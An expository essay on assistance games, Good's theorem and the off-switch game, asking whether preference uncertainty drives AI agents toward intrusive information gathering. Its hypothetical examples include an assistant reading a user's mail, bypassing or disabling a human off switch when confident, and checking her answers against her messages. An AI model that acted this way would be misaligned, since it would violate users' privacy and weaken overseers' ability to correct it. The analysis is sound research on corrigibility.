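# Whether preference uncertainty gives AI agents a drive toward intrusive information gathering

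## The question and how the value of information is measured

Some proposed AI agents are designed with preference uncertainty, meaning that they aim at what a person wants but have only a probability distribution over what that is. In the usual design, engineers write down an objective or a reward signal, and the system pursues it as given. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and several colleagues have argued since the 2010s that much of the danger from AI comes from this usual design. Nobody can write down everything people care about, and an agent that is certain of a wrong objective has a reason to stop people from correcting it. If the agent is instead unsure of its objective, it has a reason to pay attention to people, because what they say and do is evidence of what they want.

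That reason may reach further than the proponents would like. If knowing what Alice wants helps an agent serve her, then it might also help to put forty questions to her before breakfast, to read her messages, or to order her a slightly wrong lunch and see whether she complains. Does uncertainty about preferences give an agent a drive to learn about people in ways they would not accept? And how does that drive compare with the one an ordinary goal-directed agent has anyway? ("Drive" is loose talk for behaviour that an agent's own calculations favour across many situations. It implies no urge.)

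An agent can learn about a person by asking, observing or experimenting. Alice usually knows when an agent is asking her something, and she can refuse to answer. The main problem with questions is that they burden her by taking time, interrupting her and sometimes touching on things she would rather not discuss. Observation can take none of her time, and she may never notice it, so it can happen without her consent. In an experiment, the agent changes something in Alice's surroundings to see how she reacts. She bears the consequences of the trials that go badly, and many experiments work only if she does not know about them. Intrusive information gathering is learning about people in ways they have not agreed to, or in ways that burden, deceive or harm them. Because this definition concerns the method, an agent could learn a great deal about Alice without intruding on her if she were happy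 to tell it.

### Agents, people and a shared objective

Most of the formal work treats the agent as an expected-utility maximiser, meaning that it picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that this is a substantive assumption about how an agent reasons, though it leaves the agent's goals open. Real systems may not fit it. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, concedes that nothing in the architecture of current language models obviously corresponds to such a rule, but still uses the assumption. Results about expected-utility maximisers show which behaviour a given set of beliefs and goals would favour, but whether a particular product behaves that way is an empirical question.

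The standard model of an agent with preference uncertainty is the assistance game. Two players, a human and an assistant, act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on solving such games at scale, researchers first introduced the model under the names "hidden-goal MDPs" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

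*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a current version of this setup, in which both players know the starting probabilities over $\theta$ and the assistant updates its belief after each human action. How much an action reveals depends on how the assistant expects the human to behave under each possible $\theta$. For example, an agent learns something from seeing Alice skip lunch only if it has a view about what she would have done if she were hungry.

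The players in an assistance game share the reward, so they have no conflict of interest and differ only in what they know. Ill will therefore can't explain any intrusion that occurs.

### What a piece of information is worth

Write $U(a,\theta)$ for how good action $a$ is for the person if her preferences are $\theta$. An agent that acts now picks the action with the best average over its current beliefs, and so expects $\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)]$. Suppose instead that it first learns the answer $e$ to some question and then acts. It will pick the best action in light of that answer. It does not yet know which answer will come, so it averages over them. The value of information is the difference:

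$$\mathrm{VOI} = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)\mid e]\;-\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)].$$

The cost of learning is left out on purpose, to be set against this number afterwards.

Neth works through a simple example from Russell. Rob is an AI assistant that could book Alice into an expensive hotel. Rob does not know how much she would like it, and treats every value between −40 and 60 as equally likely. Doing nothing is worth 0. The average value of booking is 10, so if Rob has to decide now, it books the hotel.

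Now suppose Rob first finds out whether Alice wants the hotel. There is a 60% chance that she does, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. If she doesn't, Rob does nothing. The expected value is $0.6 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 0 = 18$, so the information is worth $18 - 10 = 8$. The whole gain comes from avoiding the 40% of bookings that Alice doesn't want. Their average value is $-20$, so avoiding them adds $0.4 \times 20 = 8$.

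In Russell's version, Rob learns by deferring to Alice, which means he proposes the booking and lets her decide. The same answer would also be worth 8 if Rob got it from Alice's private correspondence, because the formula depends only on what the agent learns, not on how it learns it. The intrusiveness of a method therefore affects the result only if it is subtracted as a separate penalty.

Two variations on the hotel example show how much an agent has reason to learn. Suppose first that Rob can learn only whether the value is above 20. There is a 40% chance that it is, in which case the average value is 40 and Rob books. Otherwise the average is −10 and Rob does not book. Rob's expected value is therefore 16, compared with 10 from booking without learning anything, so the information is worth 6. Now suppose Rob can learn the exact value. That is worth 8, no more than learning whether the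 value is positive, because Rob has only two options and the sign determines which is better.

This changes if there is a third option, a plain hotel that Rob knows Alice values at 20. Rob would book that one if it had to decide at once. Learning only whether she would like the expensive hotel at all raises the expected value from 20 to 26. Learning whether she values that hotel above 20 raises the expected value to 28. The more options an agent has, the finer the detail about a person that can be useful. An assistant that chooses among ten thousand hotels, or that writes Alice's letters, has a use for very fine detail.

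### Good's theorem and its conditions

The value of information was positive in all of these cases, and under certain conditions it can never be negative. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967, and Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s.

The proof is short. Call the best action on current information $a^*$. Whatever answer $e$ arrives, the agent can still take $a^*$. So the best action after hearing $e$ must be at least as good, in light of $e$, as $a^*$ is:

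$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)\mid e] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[U(a^*,\theta)\mid e].$$

Multiply both sides by $P(e)$ and add up over all possible answers. The left side becomes the value of learning first. On the right, averaging the conditional expectations over all the answers gives back the original expectation $\mathbb{E}[U(a^*,\theta)]$, which is the value of acting now. So learning first is never worse in expectation. (In expectation only. A particular true answer can still lead an agent into a worse choice.)

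The two sides are equal exactly when $a^*$ remains a best action after every possible answer. Information that could not change the action is therefore worth nothing, even if it changes the agent's beliefs a lot. Suppose Rob can find out whether Alice values the expensive hotel above 50. His estimate rises from 10 to 55 if she does and drops to 5 if she doesn't. Rob books either way, so the information is worth 0.

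The same reasoning limits the value of a second channel. Once Alice has answered a question truthfully, reading her messages for the same answer adds nothing.

This is good for Alice's privacy if the agent has a single narrow task, but not necessarily if it will serve her for years. A fact that makes no difference to the choice of tonight's hotel may well change some action next spring, and the formula includes that effect when applied to the agent's whole future course of action. Very few lasting facts about a person are certain to be useless to a general-purpose assistant.

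Good's theorem rests on several assumptions, and its critics have found a counterexample for nearly every one.

- Learning is free: it costs nothing, removes no options, and does not alter what the options are worth. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the case of a reader who can look up the villain of a crime novel before deciding whether to read it. She rationally declines, since knowing would spoil the book.
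- Learning does not disturb the facts in question. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He is sure that it's dry, he explains, because he lit it a little while ago to check.
- The agent may ignore what it learns. The proof needs $a^*$ to stay available. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) treats agents that work with a range of probabilities and judge options by the worst of them. For such an agent even free information can have negative value if it must act on the signal.
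- The agent maximises expected utility with exact probabilities, and is certain that it will update by the rules of probability and then choose the best action. Neth doubts that any real agent could be certain of this, because exact updating is computationally intractable. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes may also refuse free information, for fear that it will mislead them.
- The agent's choices are not themselves evidence about, or causes of, the state of the world. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list this among the conditions, along with some technical ones on the starting probabilities. They also note an old result of the economist Jack Hirshleifer: when other people respond to the fact that someone is acquiring information, everybody can end up worse off.

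Schwarz thinks the theorem, as usually stated, is plainly false. Skyrms, who had made several of the same assumptions explicit, calls it a "beautifully lucid answer" to a fundamental question. They disagree less than this suggests, because the inequality holds whenever its conditions are met. The open question is how often those conditions are met when the subject of study is a person.

Asking, experimenting and observing meet Good's conditions to different degrees. A question takes Alice's time, so it isn't free, and it may also give her a new idea. Neth mentions that Rob's proposal might change Alice's preferences, and raises the further worry that Rob would then have a reason to make them easier to satisfy. An experiment deliberately changes the facts. If Alice knows that an agent is watching her, she may behave differently, which is the kind of response Hirshleifer had in mind. Observation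 that Alice never notices comes closest to meeting Good's conditions, because it takes none of her time and changes neither her behavior nor the available options. It fails to be free only if the agent counts violating Alice's wish not to be watched as a loss, whether or not she finds out. So if a designer leaves that wish out of the model, information from spying on Alice counts as free.

Alice may also not have a settled preference yet. Good's theorem deals with facts, which for Rob include Alice's preferences. London and Mohseni consider an agent unsure of its own values, and prove a companion result that stopping to refine one's values before acting has strictly positive expected utility under two conditions. The agent must currently value each option at the average of the values it expects to assign it after reflection, and it must consider it possible that reflection will reveal distinctions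 that matter. If Alice is in that position, Rob's question prompts her to form the preference he is asking about. That may well be good for her, but it makes asking harder to distinguish from experimenting.

### When the agent cannot learn

Preference uncertainty does not by itself make an agent humble or cautious, though it is sometimes presented that way. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) restates the well-known result that if an agent choosing step by step under uncertainty can learn nothing more about its objective, it behaves exactly as if its objective were the average of the candidate objectives.

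If no evidence about $\theta$ will ever reach the agent, its behaviour can't depend on $\theta$, and the expected value of any course of action is the probability-weighted sum of its values under each candidate objective. Because expectations add, that sum equals the value of the same course of action under the averaged objective $\bar{R} = \mathbb{E}[R_\theta]$. The agent therefore ranks every plan exactly as an agent certain of $\bar{R}$ would. If Rob has no way to learn about Alice, it books the hotel, as would an agent certain that the hotel was worth exactly 10 to her. If the range is widened to run from −4,000 to 4,020, the average is still 10, and Rob still books.

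Preference uncertainty changes behaviour only where the agent expects to learn something. Removing the agent's interest in information would therefore also remove the safety benefits of the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rely on this in their model, where the off switch is useful because the agent learns something about its objective when a human presses it.

Expecting to learn has two effects that are easy to run together. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, isolate one of them. In their assistance game the human reveals the whole objective at some random moment. Until then the agent can learn nothing, and nothing it does can bring the moment forward. They prove that the value of a plan splits into two parts. One part is the average reward collected before the revelation. The other is the agent's ability, from wherever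 it then stands, to pursue the range of objectives that might turn out to be the true one. If the human has a fixed chance $p$ of revealing the objective at each step, the agent does best by following a modified reward,

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}_R[V^*_R(s)],$$

where $V^*_R(s)$ is the most the agent could achieve from situation $s$ if $R$ were the objective. (It also discounts later rewards more steeply, by a factor of $1-p$ per step.) With $p$ at zero only the average is left. As $p$ rises, the agent gives more weight to keeping its options open. One of their test environments has a crate that the agent can shove irreversibly into a corner, which is the sort of thing an agent should avoid if it might later turn out that someone wanted the crate elsewhere.

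This agent is careful, and it has no reason to pester anybody because pestering would not work. If it has a way to make the answer come sooner, or to find it without waiting, the second effect appears and the agent benefits from seeking the information. Turner and colleagues warn that keeping one's options open can be harmful in a world shared with people, since an agent may preserve its abilities by preventing people from correcting it.

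### What an agent with a known goal would want to know

An agent can be interested in people without preference uncertainty. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal would give an agent basic drives to protect itself, preserve its goals and acquire resources. Later lists of these drives include acquiring information.

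Tarsney makes this precise by considering an expected-utility maximiser whose goals we know nothing about, so we treat them as drawn at random with no outcome favoured in advance. Each option gives the agent a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that it could bring about through its later choices. Tarsney's Proposition 1 covers the case where one option offers every lottery that another does, plus others. The agent is then more likely than not to choose the option with the larger set, though it may be indifferent. The larger set always contains whatever the agent would have picked from the smaller one, and for any extra lottery, some possible goals make that lottery strictly better than everything in the smaller set.

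Proposition 2 concerns a larger set that extends the smaller one in every direction. The agent can take its favourite lottery from the smaller set, shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and stay inside the larger set. So it prefers the larger set with probability 1, and will accept some loss or risk to get it.

Information fits this scheme. An agent that learns a fact before acting can still take the action it would have taken in ignorance, whatever the fact turns out to be, so it loses no lotteries. It may also gain new ones, in which its action depends on what it learns. This is another form of Good's theorem, and it makes information a convergent goal for agents with almost any goals.

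Tarsney notes that real options rarely stand in these neat relations, since most open some possibilities and close others, and that information is almost never free. Still, the general direction is clear, and it applies to information about people too. Suppose an agent has the definite goal of making as much money as possible from selling hotel rooms, and thinks the most Alice would pay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Its best single price is 50, which she accepts half the time, for an expected revenue of 25. If it could learn her exact limit before setting the price, it would charge that amount, and its expected revenue would be 50. The information is therefore worth 25 to the agent, which, unlike Rob with its two options, benefits from knowing the precise figure.

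In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) concludes that AI agents will act to make observations even where others consider the information secret. An agent learns its model of the world from observations, so better observations improve its predictions and make it more successful at whatever it aims for. If its goals conflict with other people's, it will also keep secrets from them and mislead them.

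But Hibbard objects to calling any of this a drive. An agent spies only if spying raises its expected utility, and a designer could in principle write a utility function that ranks histories with spying below histories without it. People can't list their values well enough to write that function, however. Hibbard's remedy is to have the agent learn human values statistically, but this also requires the agent to find out a great deal about people. The preface describes the resulting design, with some regret, as "collectivist and intrusive".

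### What preference uncertainty adds

Compared with this baseline, preference uncertainty widens the range of tasks in which facts about people matter. The room-selling agent studies Alice because her behaviour affects its takings. An agent stacking crates in an empty warehouse, with a fixed idea of how they should stand, has no such reason to study anyone. But if it is unsure how the owner wants the crates stacked, it has a reason to learn her wishes, because they determine what counts as success, even though she is miles away and will never interfere.

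It also changes which harms the agent counts. The room-selling agent cares about Alice's objections to surveillance only so far as they might cost it money, so hiding the surveillance solves its problem. Rob's objective is Alice's own welfare, so if she would hate to have her mail read, Rob weighs her dislike against the benefit of a better booking. Suppose the information in her mail is worth 8 to her. If her dislike of having it read amounts to 12, Rob leaves the mail alone. If it amounts to 5, reading the mail gains 3 on balance, but a quick question that gets the same information and bothers her by only 1 gains 7, so Rob asks. An agent of this kind has good reason to ask when asking is possible and bothers the person little.

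One of the two weaknesses in this protection is that it treats Alice's lack of consent only as a loss to be weighed against the value of the information. If the mail is the only channel and reading it lowers her utility by 5, Rob reads it whether or not she has agreed. That is intrusive information gathering by the definition above, even though Rob expects her to be better off.

The other weakness comes from the result about averages. How much Alice minds is itself one of the preferences Rob is unsure of, and as long as Rob can't learn it, Rob acts on the average. Say nine people in ten would lose 1 unit of utility from having their mail read, and the tenth would lose 41. The average loss is 5, which is less than the information's value of 8, so Rob reads everybody's mail. Preference uncertainty doesn't protect the one person in ten who loses 41, even though Rob calculated correctly.

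Letting Rob ask permission first would help her. Knowing the answer, Rob gains 7 from each of the nine and leaves the tenth alone, for an average gain of 6.3 instead of 3. The permission question is therefore worth 3.3, and an agent will ask it if asking reduces its gain by less than that. So much depends on whether the agent has an easy and honest way to find out what people will tolerate before it tries anything on them.

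The agent's added interest in people fades as it learns, provided their preferences are fixed. Once Rob knows what Alice likes, further facts about her tastes no longer change its choices, so they are worth nothing. Many models have this property because they hold $\theta$ constant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences change from one round to the next, which is surely more realistic. An agent that expects Alice's tastes to drift has a reason to keep asking or watching for as long as it works for her.

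## The off-switch game: waiting for a person as a way to learn

When Rob proposed the expensive hotel and let Alice decide, the proposal gained 8 because her answer showed whether she wanted the booking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generalise this choice in the off-switch game, a small assistance game in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person's permission. Their result is the standard formal argument that preference uncertainty makes an agent accept correction. The argument treats the person's veto purely as a source of information, so the same calculation gives the robot its reason to accept correction and its reason to learn about the person.

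Omohundro pointed out that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to protect itself since, in Russell's phrase, it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In 2015 Nate Soares and others looked for utility functions that would remove this reason, but at best they got an agent that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. The off-switch game was an attempt to give the agent a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

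### Moves and payoffs

The robot is considering a single action, whose value to the person is $U$. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first, and both receive the same payoff.

| Robot's move | She switches it off | She lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | $U$ |
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

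Acting at once covers every way of bypassing her, including disabling the switch. Write $\pi(U)$ for the probability that she lets the action go ahead when its value is $U$. The robot's incentive to defer is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

The result depends on $\pi$ changing with $U$. Suppose lightning controls the switch instead of a person, so that the robot survives with a fixed probability $p$. Waiting is then worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which never exceeds the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. A robot that models the person's decision as a random event independent of $U$ therefore never gains by waiting for her.

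### Why deferring pays

Now suppose she is perfectly rational and lets the action go ahead exactly when $U \geq 0$. Let $G = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ be the average good the action would do, counting the cases where it is harmful as zero. Let $L = \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]$ be the average harm, counting the good cases as zero. Waiting is worth $G$, because she blocks all the harm. Acting at once is worth $G - L$. So

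$$\Delta = G - \max\{G-L,\,0\} = \min\{G,\,L\}.$$

This is Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Neither $G$ nor $L$ can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, both numbers are positive and waiting is strictly better.

In the hotel example $G$ is 18 and $L$ is 8, which gives an incentive to defer of 8. This equals the value of learning whether $U$ is positive, and the two are equal in general. Suppose the robot could learn this from another source and then choose freely. It would act if $U$ was positive and switch itself off if not, for an expected value of $G$, the same as waiting. Deferring therefore amounts to learning the sign of $U$ without being able to ignore the answer, and the robot loses nothing by this restriction as long as the answer is always right.

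An agent that is certain of $U$ has nothing to learn by waiting. One of $G$ and $L$ is then zero, so the agent is indifferent to a perfectly rational person's veto. If it also believes that she might choose wrongly, it strictly prefers to decide for itself. Preference uncertainty does improve on this ordinary agent with a known goal.

The gain from deferring shrinks quickly as the agent becomes more confident. Neth considers a case where Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40. If Rob defers, Alice has a 90% chance of approving, and the hotel is worth 45 on average when she does, so deferring is worth 40.5. Rob should still ask even though he is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, but asking gains only 0.5.

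More generally, if the range runs from $-x$ to $100-x$ and the average is positive, there is an $x/100$ chance of harm and the harm averages $x/2$, so the incentive is $x^2/200$. That is 8 when $x$ is 40, 0.5 when $x$ is 10, and 0.005 when $x$ is 1. Because the incentive shrinks a hundredfold when the worst possible harm shrinks tenfold, even a slight delay or annoyance can outweigh the incentive when the possible harm is small.

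The incentive to investigate shrinks in the same way. If Alice's answer is worth 0.5 to Rob, getting the same answer by reading her messages is worth at most 0.5. Within this game, a designer who strengthens Rob's incentive to defer also strengthens the incentive to investigate.

### A person who makes mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler can barely judge its driving.

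To study cases between the toddler and the perfectly rational adult, they use a noisily rational person, who errs more often when the options are close:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how error-prone the person is. With $\beta = 10$, she lets through an action worth 10 about 73% of the time and an action worth 40 about 98% of the time. As $\beta$ approaches zero, she becomes perfectly rational, and as $\beta$ grows, her choice approaches a coin toss.

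Theorem 2 gives the robot's incentive when its belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The proof uses a standard identity for normal distributions, $\mathbb{E}[U\pi(U)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi']$, where $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$. The left side is the value of waiting. If $\mu$ is positive, the robot's alternative is to act, which is worth $\mu$, and subtracting this leaves $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - \mu(1-\mathbb{E}[\pi])$. If $\mu$ is negative, the alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, and the remainder is $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\,\mathbb{E}[\pi]$. In both cases the factor that multiplies $|\mu|$ is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Calling that event a correction, $C$,

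$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

The term $|\mu|\Pr(C)$ is what the robot would lose by waiting if the person's corrections came at random. The other term is what it gains because her corrections depend on how good the action is. This term multiplies the robot's uncertainty by the person's average responsiveness, or how much her chance of approving rises when the action gets slightly better. The robot therefore gains a lot from waiting if it is very unsure and her approval depends strongly on how good the action is.

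Suppose a hotel's value has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, and Alice has $\beta = 10$. Numerical integration gives an average responsiveness of 0.0110, so one extra unit of value raises her chance of approving by 1.1 percentage points on average. She overrules Rob 38.7% of the time. The incentive is $900 \times 0.0110 - 10 \times 0.387$, or about 6.0. It would be 7.6 if Alice were perfectly rational, so her mistakes reduce it by about a fifth.

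If the standard deviation is 10 instead, with everything else the same, the average responsiveness is 0.0178 and the chance of a correction is 30.3%. The incentive becomes $100 \times 0.0178 - 10 \times 0.303$, about −1.3, so Rob books without asking. Alice's error rate at each value of the hotel hasn't changed, so Rob bypasses her only because it is more confident.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact boundary between these cases. If the robot's beliefs are normally distributed and the person is noisily rational, the robot does best to defer if and only if $|\mu| \leq \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. The mean is 10 in both examples, but the limit is 45 in the first and 5 in the second, so deferring is best only in the first.

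Bypassing a person who often makes mistakes may be good for her. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Smitha Milli and others showed that a robot that infers an imperfectly rational person's preferences and acts on them can do better than one that follows her orders literally. But this assumes the robot has a good model of her.

A designer might try to keep the robot deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated market where customers have different tastes and each gives the robot a noisy signal of her own. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Inflating its uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. Inflated uncertainty would also make the robot overestimate the value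 of information about people, which matters if it can learn in ways other than asking.

### Which mistakes count

The normal distribution and the particular error curve are convenient assumptions with little else behind them. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dispense with both. They represent an irrational person as a rational one with a random utility function, which is sometimes her true one and sometimes its exact opposite. This lets them use ordinary game theory for any belief and any pattern of errors. They find that the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability $p$ that the action is good, its average value $e_+$ if good and $e_-$ if bad, and the probabilities $r_+$ and $r_-$ that she chooses correctly in each case. Waiting is worth

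$$p\,r_+\,e_+ + (1-p)(1-r_-)\,e_-.$$

Waiting is better than acting at once when the harm prevented by Alice's correct vetoes is greater than the good lost to her mistaken ones. Her mistaken approvals don't count against waiting, because the robot would have done the same harm by acting alone. A robot that would otherwise act therefore has a reason to bypass Alice if she nervously refuses good proposals, but not if she agrees to everything, even though she is then useless as a safeguard.

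Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that the robot in this version never learns anyone's preferences, and that a person who sometimes minimises her own utility is an odd model of human error. In their version, the person first sends the robot some comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot fits a statistical model of her tastes to these comparisons, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. Benavoli and colleagues confirm that when she is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is still uncertain about her utility. The comparisons make the robot useful to her, but by reducing its uncertainty they also reduce its reason to defer.

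### Agents that do not value learning

Neth has two objections to the claim that uncertain agents will defer. One is that some reasonable agents don't value learning, because they don't meet the conditions of Good's theorem.

One example is an agent that gives special weight to bad outcomes, as in philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a booking is worth 10 to Alice and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. Before deciding, Rob can get a free hint that is right 70% of the time. An expected-utility maximiser would book even after an unfavourable hint, since the booking would still be worth 3.8 on average, so the hint neither helps nor harms that agent.

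Suppose Rob scores each plan by starting from the worst outcome and adding every possible improvement weighted by the square of its probability. Booking at once scores $-20 + 0.9^2 \times 30 = 4.3$. After an unfavourable hint, booking would score −1.1, so Rob would give it up. If Rob takes the hint, it therefore loses 20 in 3% of cases, gets nothing in 34%, and gains 10 in 63%. That plan scores $-20 + 0.97^2 \times 20 + 0.63^2 \times 10 = 2.8$, so Rob refuses the hint. Taking the hint scores lower because in 27% of cases Alice would have liked the hotel, but Rob gives it up after an unfavourable hint.

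Agents can also avoid information if they work with ranges of probabilities and dislike the resulting ambiguity, or if they doubt their own updating. Such doubt is reasonable, because nobody knows a fast general method for exact updating, and approximating it is equally hard in general. For some continuous quantities, no program can compute the update at all. A sufficiently capable agent would presumably also notice that it is a physical system whose updating can go wrong. Neth has shown elsewhere that any non-zero chance of faulty updating makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

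One reply is that developers should not build agents averse to risk or ambiguity. Neth answers that many people are averse to both and might want their assistants to be too.

The objection has less force in the original game than elsewhere. If a perfectly rational Alice makes the decision herself, the result is $\max(U,0)$, which is at least as good as either acting or switching off for every value of $U$, so no amount of caution about bad outcomes makes deferring to her a worse choice. The objection applies when the answer is only a hint, or when Rob has to process the answer and might do so badly. Most of what an agent can observe about a person is only a hint. A cautious agent could therefore turn down the ambiguous evidence in someone's browsing history and still accept a clear yes or no from her. Where the objection succeeds, it weakens both the reason to defer and the reason to snoop.

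### Answers that mislead

The other objection grants that Rob values learning and questions whether Rob learns the truth. Rob might mishear Alice. She might be lying for strategic reasons, or have deceived herself about what she wants. Suppose that, for whatever reason, her response is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, whether or not she would like the hotel. With the range from −10 to 90, deferring is then worth

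$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 - 0.1\,\varepsilon \times 5 = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon.$$

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob books without asking if the error rate $\varepsilon$ is above about 1.2%. This threshold is lower when Rob is more confident. If the range runs from −1 to 99, the threshold is about 0.01%.

Yet Rob satisfies every condition of Good's theorem here and never objects to more information. Deferring differs from learning because an agent that defers has to carry out whatever Alice decides, while an agent that only listens can still do as it likes. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while listening is worth exactly 40 because Rob would book the hotel whichever answer it heard. Neth remarks that this offers little reassurance, since an agent with an incentive to listen may still ignore what it hears.

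Rob is arguably right to ignore a probable mistake, and Neth agrees if Rob's starting probabilities are sensible. But the off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly, since the agent would defer in any case. If people's answers can be misleading, whether the agent defers depends on its starting probabilities, and getting those right is presumably as hard as writing down the correct objective. Russell imagines a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. An agent that was confident enough of the plan and slightly doubtful of people's answers would go ahead without asking.

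Programming the agent to assume that people never mislead it would restore deference, but this false assumption about human psychology would make it do badly at many tasks, including negotiation games such as Diplomacy. Neth sees no good evidence that failures to defer would be rare, and even if they were, that would not help much, since one irreversible action may be enough to do serious harm.

Misleading answers affect curiosity differently from an aversion to learning, because they lower the value of asking without lowering the value of knowing. For the less confident Rob, whose range runs from −40 to 60, deferring is now worth $18 - 26\varepsilon$, so he tolerates an error rate of up to 31% before booking alone. At 20%, deferring is worth 12.8. If Rob knew for certain whether Alice wants the hotel, the expected value would be 18, so even after he asks her, a perfectly reliable second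 source would be worth another 5.2.

If her answers are always truthful, Rob learns nothing more from a second source. Once Rob doubts them, it has a reason to check what she says against her messages, her spending or her face. That reason is stronger when more is at stake and when she seems less reliable, and a person who guards her privacy by giving vague or false answers strengthens it. This is the clearest way the off-switch game leads from deference towards intrusion, although the game itself gives Rob no second source.

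Neth concludes more generally that proving an agent will defer requires strong assumptions, which real agents may not satisfy. But such a proof doesn't have to rely on preference uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions a framework by Nayebi that provably makes agents accept correction by ranking their objectives in strict order, so that no gain on a lower objective can outweigh a loss on a higher one. This design would not require the agent to treat a veto as information.

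### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, so each player sees only part of the situation. The two still share one payoff, and the person is perfectly rational. In some of these games, the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff has the robot act without waiting for her.

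In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
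|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. If she has version 1.0, running unknown code is worth $(3-5)/2 = -1$ on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth $(-1+5)/2 = 2$, so she agrees. The code therefore runs only in the bottom row, and the expected payoff is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. Legacy code gives +3 or −1. With modern code, the user refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which gives 0 or +5. The expected payoff is $(3-1+0+5)/4 = 7/4$, and no other pair of strategies does as well. Always asking is worse because on version 1.0 she can't tell harmless code from code that would crash her computer, so she vetoes both and misses the +3 from legacy code. Her veto is rational given what she knows, but the assistant knows more about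 the code.

If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could defer every time and the pair would earn $(3+5)/4 = 2$. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can tell the person everything it has observed. A language-model assistant talking to an attentive user may often come close to meeting this condition, but that is much less plausible for a system that has read ten thousand documents and gets a one-word reply.

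Letting the assistant communicate only part of what it observes can make it defer to the person less often. In one game, the assistant may observe any of three things. If it can send no messages, it does best to defer every time. If it can send one of two messages, it does best to defer in only two of the three cases, and these can be arbitrarily improbable. The messages help her decide well in those two rare cases, and the assistant makes the best use of this by not leaving the common third case to her. With three messages, it can tell her everything it observes and again does best to defer every time.

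Giving the person more information can also reduce deference. In a variant of the file-deletion game, there are three versions of the operating system. If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to ask every time, and the expected payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the assistant does best to run one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff is 4/3. Always asking would then give 7/6, so the extra information helps either way, but it helps more if the assistant sometimes acts without asking. Giving the assistant less information can reduce deference too. In another example, an assistant that can't tell "some" bugs in a program from "many" defers less than one that can.

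Garber and colleagues consider why anyone should mind these strategies if they maximise the person's own payoff. They reply that a formal payoff may leave out something she cares about, perhaps keeping control of her computer. Their examples show that the original guarantee can fail, but they leave open how often games like these arise in practice.

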